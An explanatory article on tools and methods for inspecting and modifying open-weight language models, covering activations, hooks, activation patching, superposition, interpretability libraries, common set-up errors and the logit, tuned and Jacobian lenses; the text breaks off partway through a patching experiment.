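# Tools for inspecting and modifying open language models

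## What an open language model contains and what access to it permits

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. A chat assistant repeats this step, adding one piece of text at a time until the reply is complete. The computation depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish them, so anyone can download the file, run the model and examine what happens between the prompt and the reply. Models with published weights are called open-weight models.

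Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Free libraries and web pages now handle much of the programming, so a person without research training can record a model's internal numbers, alter them and see how the answer changes. Working out what the change shows about the model is harder.

### One prompt through GPT-2 small

The usual teaching example is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. It is weak by present standards, but *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2 in an interactive web page for beginners because it runs fast and its architecture resembles that of later models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the reference settings published by Hugging Face, a company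 that hosts models for download.

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the free library TransformerLens, runs this model on the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each word in this prompt is one token, and the comma and a marker for the start of the text bring the total to 17. Other words are split, as Cho and colleagues show with "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". A space before a word is part of the word's token, so adding or removing a space can change what the model receives.

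Each token then selects a row of 768 numbers from a large table, its embedding, and the program adds a second row that encodes the token's position in the text. From here on the model carries one 768-number vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in, so at the end of GPT-2 small the vector at each position is a plain sum:

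final vector = embedding + 12 attention outputs + 12 MLP outputs

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, from the vector at each position. Each has 64 numbers. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. Another matrix expands the average to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at the current position.

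In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of what the heads do with such prompts. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the last token, where it reduces how much a later group of heads attends to "John". Those later heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

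After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a function to each that pushes most negative values close to zero, and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Wang and colleagues focused on the heads and left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first.

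At the last position, the program normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The highest in the TransformerLens run were these:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% |

To get probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for "John", and e to the power 2.74 is about 15.5, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities up to rounding. Researchers often report this logit difference because it isolates the choice between the names from other factors, such as whether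 the sentence should continue with a name.

One prompt is weak evidence of a model's general ability. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that it scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task. The results probably differ because of the scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" or "them" first.

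### Weights, activations and degrees of openness

Weights are the numbers in the model's tables and matrices. They are set by training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, so they vary with the prompt. The *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, counts 124,439,808 weights in GPT-2 small and shows which parts of the model contain them. The right-hand column of the table below follows from the model's dimensions.

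| Part of the model | Weights | Activations for a 17-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | 39.4 million | 17 vectors of 768 numbers |
| Attention heads | 28.3 million | 144 grids of attention weights, each 17 by 17 |
| MLP layers | 56.7 million | 626,688 neuron values |
| Unembedding | shared with the token embeddings | 50,257 logits per position |

(The TransformerLens notebooks describe the same model as having 80 million parameters. Leaving out the embeddings gives about 85 million, which probably explains the smaller figure.)

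A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever else its makers withhold. A fully open model also comes with its training data and the code that produced it. GPT-2 is open-weight only. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, never released that text, and did not disclose the exact details of training. Someone studying GPT-2 can measure everything the model does with the sentence about John and Mary but cannot search the training text for similar sentences. Researchers can often explain how a model produces a behaviour without the training data, but they need the data to explain where the behaviour came from.

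### What a download permits

A person using a chat interface controls the prompt and sees the reply. Commercial APIs offer more settings, but Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that these APIs hide the intermediate activations. Someone who has the weights can see the activations, because they run the model themselves and can interrupt the computation at any step.

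The simplest use of this access is to record a model's activations. One command in TransformerLens runs the model and saves every activation, including the residual stream at each layer, the attention weights of all 144 heads, and the value of each neuron. Software records activations through hooks, which are small pieces of code attached to points in the model.

A hook can also replace an activation before the computation continues. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a hook sets the value vectors of a single first-layer head to zero while the model processes a sentence about language research. This raises the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct next token, from 3.999 to 5.453. The typical probability of the correct token therefore falls from about 1.8% to 0.4%.

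Replacing an activation can transfer content from one prompt to another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran a model on a prompt about the Colosseum that ended with "the city of", saved the activation from an early layer at the last token of "Colosseum", and inserted it at the matching point of a prompt about the Louvre. The predicted city changed from Paris to Rome. In another example, they set three neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B to 5, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie".

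These interventions last for one run and do not change the downloaded file. The owner can also edit the weights, either by training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by overwriting particular numbers. The edited model then behaves differently on every later prompt that involves the changed weights.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Since every neuron's value is available, researchers can go through the neurons one by one and note what each responds to. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

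*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A small case shows how this can work. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and must hold three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

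A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a concept means multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results (a dot product). If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If A and B are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts show at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. The second of the activation's two numbers changes for both B and C, so someone who looks only at that number will find a "neuron" with two meanings.

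Interference shrinks as the number of dimensions increases. Two directions picked at random in a 768-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of concepts that can be stored and still recovered with a dot product may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

That result shows what is possible, but it is less certain that large models work this way. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to prove it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof that training from a random start can produce them even when there are more neurons than concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The review adds that methods that search for directions, such as sparse autoencoders,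 can find interpretable ones even without superposition.

There is a separate reason to look for directions, at least in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 412th of the stream's 768 numbers to be more meaningful than any other direction. Layers take their input from the stream through matrix multiplication, which amounts to measuring it along many directions.

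The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for instance, which puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for models of this type, but also lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties that researchers have repeatedly predicted from single directions and influenced by moving activations along them. Searching for a direction is therefore a reasonable way to start,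 but failing to find one does not show that the model lacks the concept.

### Present, used, and able to change the answer

When someone finds a direction that seems to represent a concept, three questions remain, and they can have different answers: whether the information is present in the activation, whether the model uses it to produce the answer, and whether changing it would change the model's behaviour.

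Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so an activation may contain much information that plays no part in the current answer. Removing a part may also change little even when the model uses that part. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that normally do not copy it began to do so. Someone who tested only by removal could have concluded that the original heads were unimportant.

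Setting three neurons in Llama-3-8B to 5 produced the word "lie", but that does not show that the model ordinarily relies on those neurons to tell truth from falsehood. A value of 5 may be far outside their normal range. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave the example to show how their code works, and it includes no comparison with three other neurons set to the same value.

The difference between correlation and cause underlies these cases. Wang and colleagues found that the more a copying head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They had located these heads by replacing the activations of one head at a time with activations from sentences containing unrelated names. When they did this to the copying heads, the correct name's lead dropped sharply. Because they made the change themselves and held the rest of the input fixed, the drop is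 evidence of cause, not just correlation.

A number from such an experiment needs a baseline, which is the result of a simpler method or of a case with nothing to find. Even the John and Mary prompt needs one because, according to TransformerLens, the last normalisation step in GPT-2 small raises the score of "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1 logit regardless of the sentence. Running the sentence twice, with the roles exchanged the second time, corrects for this. When John gives the milk, "Mary" leads by 2.738 logits; when Mary gives it, "John" leads by 4.276. Averaging the two leads cancels any constant preference for either name, and the remaining 3.5 logits reflect how the model handles who gave the milk to whom.

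Methods that learn from examples also need a test on held-out examples, which were not used for fitting. For example, a small classifier, or probe, might be fitted to final-position activations from 100 prompts to predict whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. It classifies all 100 correctly, but with 768 numbers per example it could have done the same with random labels, so the perfect score is not evidence that the activations contain this information. On 100 new prompts it gets 82 right. If the correct name came first in 80 of those, always answering "first" would score 80, so the probe's score is almost no evidence either. If the prompts were evenly divided, the baseline would be 50, and the activations very likely contain the information. Testing whether the model uses it would take a further experiment, in which the activation is exchanged for one from a prompt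 with the opposite answer to see whether the output changes accordingly. The result would then be compared with an exchange between two prompts that have the same answer.

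## Choosing a question, a model and a tool

Suppose a small chat model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. To learn which words of the prompt pushed it towards Sydney, a researcher only needs to change the words and watch the output. To learn whether "Canberra" was ever a strong candidate, the researcher has to record activations partway through the model. To learn whether a particular layer is responsible, the researcher has to replace that layer's activations and see if the answer changes. Checking whether the model makes the same mistake with other countries takes a few hundred prompts, which are tedious to enter on a web page but easy to run from a short program.

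It therefore helps to write the question down before opening a tool, and to phrase it so that the answer could be no. For example, "Does the model rank the correct capital first at some middle layer, in at least half of the cases where its answer is wrong?" can be tested, while "How does the model think about Australia?" is too vague. The specific question also settles most of the practical choices. Answering it requires a model small enough to run hundreds of times and a tool that records the residual stream at every layer, but doesn't yet require modifying anything.

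### The routes open to a non-specialist

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, requires no code. A visitor can look up a feature (a direction that a separate network has learned from a model's activations), read the texts that activate it most, test it on new text, and strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. *Transformer Explainer*, the teaching page by Cho and colleagues, shows attention weights and next-token probabilities for any sentence the visitor types, but it covers only GPT-2.

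Free Python libraries allow more. TransformerLens and NNsight, the general-purpose ones, can record or replace activations almost anywhere in a model. nnterp is a thin layer over NNsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. InterpKit runs whole procedures with single commands. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) gives an example in which a single line loads GPT-2, builds a steering vector from the words "aquatic" and "earth", and prints the model's continuation of "My favorite animal is the" with and without the vector.

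The Interpreto library is well suited to finding which words of a prompt mattered. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods for scoring words, some of which alter the input and measure the effect on the output. Scoring usually takes seconds. The library's second module searches activations for recurring patterns. Small runs take minutes on a gaming graphics card, and large ones can take hours.

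The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, hosts models too large for a personal machine. The user writes NNsight code, adds the setting `remote=True`, and receives the requested activations. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the free service is open only to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, and NDIF also offers Workbench, a browser version that needs no code. People who do not qualify can run NNsight on their own hardware or on a rented machine.

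A coding assistant can write the code for any of these libraries. NDIF's *nnsight* page includes instruction packs for two assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Lin and colleagues describe a community project, MechInterp-Replication, in which the user asks an assistant in plain language to repeat a published experiment on a chosen model. The user still needs to check the code, since a program can run without errors but measure the wrong thing.

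| Route | Skill needed | Models covered | What can be read | What can be changed | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | None | 43 listed; tools differ by model | Features, example texts, influence diagrams | Strength of features during a run | Active, with frequent additions |
| *Transformer Explainer* | None | GPT-2 | Attention weights, next-token probabilities | The prompt and sampling settings | Teaching page |
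| TransformerLens | Basic Python | About 9,000, in 48 architectures | Activations at named points in every layer | The same activations | Version 3.0 since April 2026 |
| NNsight | Basic Python and the model's own layer names | Any model written in PyTorch | Input and output of every part, and many steps inside | The same values | In wide use; version 0.6.2 works with coding assistants |
| nnterp | Basic Python | Over 50 variants | Outputs of layers, attention and MLPs | The same outputs | Small library, described in 2025 |
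| InterpKit | Command line | Models on Hugging Face | Results of ready-made procedures | Activations, by steering | Early beta in April 2026 |
| Interpreto | Basic Python | Over 15 architectures tested | Importance of words, learned patterns | Input words | Documented, with an online gallery |
| interp-engine | Python and a suitable graphics card | Over 50 tested by its developer | 34 points per model, where the architecture has them | The same points | First version, August 2026 |
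| NDIF | Basic Python, or none with Workbench | A hosted list that includes Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | As NNsight | As NNsight | Free to eligible users |
| Coding assistant | Plain language, plus the ability to check results | Those of the library it uses | As the library | As the library | Instruction packs exist for NNsight |

For small experiments, speed is rarely a reason to choose one library over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries on a batch of 32 examples and found similar speeds. Replacing the activations of one MLP layer took about 0.1 seconds in GPT-2 XL and about 2.3 seconds in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

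It matters more when a large model has to write long replies. Companies serve such models with inference engines, which are programs optimised for fast generation. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that these engines save money by disabling features that developers could otherwise use. Its plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source engine, restores some of this access. interp-engine is also built on vLLM. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, claims over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 7 times the speed in a demonstration on that model. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts the output from many prompts processed together. Lin also reports that comparing interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of other tools exposed errors in some of those tools. These are the developer's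 own claims, though he has published the comparison scripts so others can repeat the tests.

### How a hook works

All the libraries depend on some form of hook, a function that the software calls after a chosen part of the model finishes and before the next part receives the result. The function can record the result and return it unchanged, or return a different value for the rest of the model to use.

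The following pseudocode records an activation from one prompt and inserts it into another:

```
function record(output):
    saved = copy of output at the last token
    return output

function replace(output):
    output at the last token = saved
    return output

attach record to layer 5
run the model on "The capital of Austria is"
remove record

attach replace to layer 5
run the model on "The capital of Australia is"
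remove replace
```

If the second run answers "Vienna", the activation at that point was enough to transfer the answer. The first function saves a copy because some libraries reuse memory, so a later edit could overwrite the saved value. The code removes each hook after use because a hook left in place would alter every later run.

To write a longer reply, a model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then usually processes each new token in its own pass, so a hook fires again for each token. An instruction such as "replace the activation at position 6" makes sense only in the first pass, because each later pass contains a single position. NNsight lets the user specify the steps at which a change applies.

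NNsight also hides the hooks behind ordinary-looking code. The user writes a line to request a layer's output, and the program waits at that line until the model has computed it. Users must therefore request layers in the order the model computes them. Requesting layer 2 after layer 5 produces an error, so the mistake is easy to notice.

Standard hooks typically capture only what enters or leaves a part of the model, not the steps inside it, as *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out. Hooks often cannot read attention weights, because fast attention methods compute them in small pieces and never store the full grid. nnterp therefore switches to a slower method when the user asks for attention weights.

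Recording can also change a model's output slightly. Yu and colleagues compared runs of a small Qwen model with and without their own hooks. Most hook points left the output identical bit for bit, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it when the model used 16-bit numbers. Those hooks forced the software to round values it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. At 32 bits the difference disappeared.

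### Memory, and what quantisation costs

The first limit on the choice of model is whether its weights fit in memory. Most models store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 GB

before it has processed a single word. That rules out many laptops and the smaller graphics cards. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, more than one 80 GB data-centre card holds. GPT-2 small takes about half a gigabyte even at 4 bytes per weight and runs on an ordinary computer.

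Recorded activations take up additional space. A common design for a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, saving the residual stream after every layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB, per token. That is very little for one prompt, but 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens need 262 GB. Keeping only the last token of each prompt at one layer reduces this to 82 MB. Attention weights grow faster, with the square of the prompt's length. With 32 heads per layer, a single prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 2 GB of attention weights. A well-defined question saves memory as well as effort because answering it usually requires only a few of these numbers.

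Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it. At 8 bits the same model takes 7 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 3.5 GB plus a small allowance for scaling factors. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so if a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the available values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Activations often stay at 16 bits, and recording them then takes as much space as before.

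The rounding shifts every activation a little. This usually doesn't change a confident answer, but if "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by only 0.05 logits, a small shift can reverse the order. Features and probes fitted to the full-precision model may also be less accurate on the quantised one. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are more sensitive because a tiny error can send a token to a different sub-network. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports this effect in one such model, Mixtral, at ordinary 16-bit precision, without quantisation.

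The safest choice is a smaller model that fits at full precision. If the work requires the large model, a researcher can run a sample of prompts at both precisions on a rented machine and compare the quantity they plan to report, such as the logit difference. Software support also limits the choice. In April 2026, TransformerLens maintainer Larson listed quantised models and models split across several graphics cards as work still to be done for the library's new loading method (*TransformerLens 3.0*, 2026).

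### Rewritten models and original ones

Different model families give the same parts different names. In Hugging Face's code, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama are at `model.model.layers`, so a script for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two approaches, both with drawbacks. TransformerLens rewrote every model in its own code, which made the names uniform but required new work for each architecture and risked small numerical differences from the original. NNsight runs the original code, which keeps the behaviour exact, but users still have to deal with the inconsistent names, and their scripts can break when that code changes.

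Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library made such a change. Layers of Llama and Qwen models had returned a bundle whose first item was the activations, but now they returned the activations alone. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments. Code that read "item 0" had been getting the activations for every prompt in the batch, and now got only those for the first prompt. If a researcher used that code to set a layer's activations to zero for a batch of 32 prompts, 31 of them would run unchanged. The average effect would shrink to about a thirty-second of its real size, and the researcher might conclude that the layer hardly matters.

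nnterp keeps the original code and renames its parts. When it loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality, so a change affects only what is computed after it. Dumas says the checks caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. He also calls them sanity checks, not guarantees. A user who edits layer 6 while believing it to be layer 5 would pass all four.

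TransformerLens has since taken a similar approach. Version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face models and gives their parts uniform names, so the rewritten models that Dumas criticised remain only in an older loading method that the maintainers plan to remove. New tests compare the wrapped models' outputs with those of the originals. Larson's figure of 9,000 models includes every model the library should be able to load. A separate compatibility table shows which of them have passed end-to-end tests.

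The change can mislead anyone who follows an older tutorial. The previous method adjusted the weights on loading, for instance by subtracting averages that the next normalisation step would remove anyway. This leaves the predicted probabilities the same but changes the activations. If the residual stream at one position is (3, 1, 2), its average is 2, so the adjusted version is (1, −1, 0). A linear probe that picks out the first number gives 3 on the original and 1 on the adjusted version. TransformerLens now leaves the weights alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so a probe from an older notebook may give wrong results on activations from a newer one without any error message.

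### Set-up errors that look like findings

Chat models are a common source of the most dangerous errors, those that leave the output fluent and the numbers reasonable. These models are trained on text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The chat template specifies how to add them. If someone passes a question to a library without these markers, the model receives text in a form it rarely saw during chat training. It may still answer, but its activations will differ from those in a normal conversation.

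Model names can also lead people to confuse base models with chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to answer requests. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the plain name refers to the base model and the suffix "it" marks the chat version, but in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the plain name refers to the chat model.

Layer numbers are ambiguous because most software counts from zero, so "layer 8" in the InterpKit example is the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers. Some tools also list the embeddings as entry 0, which raises every layer's index by one.

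| Error | Why it can go unnoticed | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chat template | The model still writes fluent text | Print the tokens the model receives and look for the turn markers |
| Base model mistaken for a chat model | Base models often answer simple questions | Read the model card, then check that a templated question gets a reply that stops by itself |
| Layer off by one | Neighbouring layers give similar results | Replace the first word with another of equal token count; at the last token, the embedding stays the same and the first layer's output changes |
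| Wrong normalisation | Middle layers still yield sensible words | Apply the same steps to the last layer; the scores must match the model's own |
| Wrong position in a batch | Filler tokens, added to even out prompt lengths, also have activations | Run one prompt alone and again in the batch, and compare |
| Change reaches one prompt only | The average effect is small but not zero | Check that the output changes for every prompt |
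| Hook left in place | The altered model still works | Run an unmodified prompt before and after; the results must match |

The normalisation test works because the last layer is the only layer where the correct scores are known. Reading a middle layer requires applying the same final normalisation before turning the vector into scores.

Reproducing a published result can test the whole set-up. On the sentence about John and Mary, GPT-2 small should give "Mary" a logit 2.738 higher than "John". The difference should be the same under either of TransformerLens' weight settings, although the individual logits may shift. The published run includes a start-of-text marker that GPT-2's own tokenizer does not add, so a user of another library has to insert it.

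Errors can also lie in the data. To illustrate their library, Poché and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a practitioner investigates an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, yet many predictions are wrong, and a search of the activations suggests that the model barely separates fear from sadness. The cause is that two data sources numbered the emotions differently. The scenario shows how easily a labelling error can be mistaken for a discovery about the model.

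### Models chosen for their ready-made aids

Beginners have good reason to pick a model that already has trained features or fitted lenses, since producing these takes data and computing time. But the selection is narrow. Of the 43 models on Neuronpedia, 21 are versions of Gemma and 12 are versions of Qwen. Gemma Scope 2, one of the largest collections of ready-made features, covers ten Gemma 3 models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026). A pattern that appears in all the models with good tools may therefore result from how two companies train their models.

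Inspection methods may work better on some model families than on others. *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI thinks before it answers* compares two lenses and reports that the newer one helped considerably on Llama and Qwen models but hardly at all on any Pythia model tested. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave clearer readings than a Pythia model with 2.8 billion. This was a two-day hobby project with few test prompts, so the result is weak evidence. If the result holds up, someone who looked only at Pythia could wrongly conclude that the model lacks information when the lens just doesn't work well on it.

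A claim about language models in general should be tested on at least two model families, preferably with a method such as replacing activations, which requires no pre-trained aids. A beginner can do this. The creator of MechInterp-Replication was still working through an introductory course when he used it on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts.

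## Reading what each layer is close to saying

A lens turns a middle layer's activation into a ranked list of words by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to it, with or without a correction. A researcher can use this list to check whether "Canberra" ranked first at some middle layer before the model answered "Sydney".

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. The user runs the model on a prompt and saves the residual stream at one token after layer ℓ, written h_ℓ. A program then goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, W_U, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

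logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and sorting the probabilities gives the list. The method needs no training and only a few lines of code.

Suppose a model with 28 layers gets 100 questions about capitals wrong, but the lens ranks the correct capital first at some layer in 55 of them. That count needs a baseline, because an answer has 28 chances to rank first on each question. If the capital of a neighbouring country also ranks first at some layer in 50 of the questions, the model may only have narrowed the answer down to capitals in the region.

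The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same running sum, but later layers can also read a concept from one direction and write it to another. For example, in a residual stream of two numbers, the unembedding matrix might read "spider" from the first and "eight" from the second, while a middle layer stores "spider" in the second and later layers move it to the first. If the middle activation is (0, 3), the logit lens gives "eight" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0, which is a clear but wrong reading.

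The logit lens has similar problems on real models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises tests by Belrose and colleagues (2023), who found that the lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

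tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the correction until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the two-number example, the correction could learn to move "spider" back to the first number. But training rewards any correction that brings the lens closer to the final answer. If "eight" usually follows when an activation contains "spider", the tuned lens can learn to report "eight" before the model has computed it.

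*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares the two older lenses with its own, the Jacobian lens, on a question whose unspoken step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". The table gives the top tokens, with layers as percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | About 38% to 58% | From about 58% |
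|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |
| Jacobian lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had the answer a little over a third of the way through and never needed "Mars".

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also uses one matrix per layer. Each matrix comes from measuring how the final vector changes when that layer's activation changes slightly.

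A Jacobian is a table of such responses. In a model with vectors of 3,584 numbers it has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns. The entry in row 5, column 9 is the rate at which the fifth number of the final vector changes when the ninth number of the middle vector increases. The lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here t is the token where the change happens and t′ is the same token or a later one, where the effect appears. Later tokens count because a model may hold a concept several words before it says it. The readout then replaces all the remaining layers with the averaged matrix:

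lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the two-number example, J_ℓ swaps the two numbers, so (0, 3) becomes (3, 0) and "spider" comes first. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and its use of that word in that context. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "eight", and in a text about comics it may raise the score of "Man". Suppose that in each of 100 prompts, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of one other word, different each time, by 3. In any single prompt, the other word's score rises more. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for each of the other words. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, although 10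 texts were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding unspoken steps.

The tuned lens is a form of regression, so it picks up whatever usually accompanies an activation, while the Jacobian measures what a small change to the activation would cause. For example, a later layer might write "eight" at strength 1 whenever "spider" is stronger than 0.5. If "spider" has strength 0 in half of the texts and 1 in the other half, a regression maps "spider" to "eight" because both rise by 1 together. The Jacobian depends on tiny changes, such as from 0 to 0.01 or from 1 to 1.01, which never cross the threshold. The effect of "spider" on "eight" is therefore 0, while "spider" itself passes through to the final vector with an effect of 1.

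This separation isn't perfect. If the strength of "spider" varied smoothly, some texts would lie close to the threshold, where a tiny change would switch on "eight". By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian and the regression agree exactly if activations follow a bell curve and nothing else affects the outcome. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the J-lens to the best possible linear readout and to describe how real models depart from it.

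### Size and availability

Fitting a J-lens takes one ordinary run of the model per text, plus one backward pass (a calculation of derivatives) for each number in the final vector. For Qwen2.5-7B that means 3,584 backward passes per text, which programs run in batches. After that, reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication per layer. *jspace-lenses*, a download page for ready-made lenses, lists this model with 28 layers and a width of 3,584. At 2 bytes per number, the lens takes up

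28 × 3,584 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.72 GB

which is about a twentieth of the space the model itself needs.

Most beginners won't have to fit a lens themselves, because they can download one. In July 2026, Neuronpedia offered lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, another download page, covers eight models. A lens is valid only for the exact weights it was fitted to. For this reason, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web page for chatting with a Qwen model while viewing its readouts, hides lenses fitted to base models, which would be invalid for the chat versions.

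### The animal that spins webs

Neuronpedia introduces the J-lens with the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

This is expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. But "webs" could bring up "spiders" by association even if the model reached the answer another way. The readout is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the activation.

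Gurnee and colleagues did this on Claude with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens gives each token its own direction in the middle layer's activation space. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

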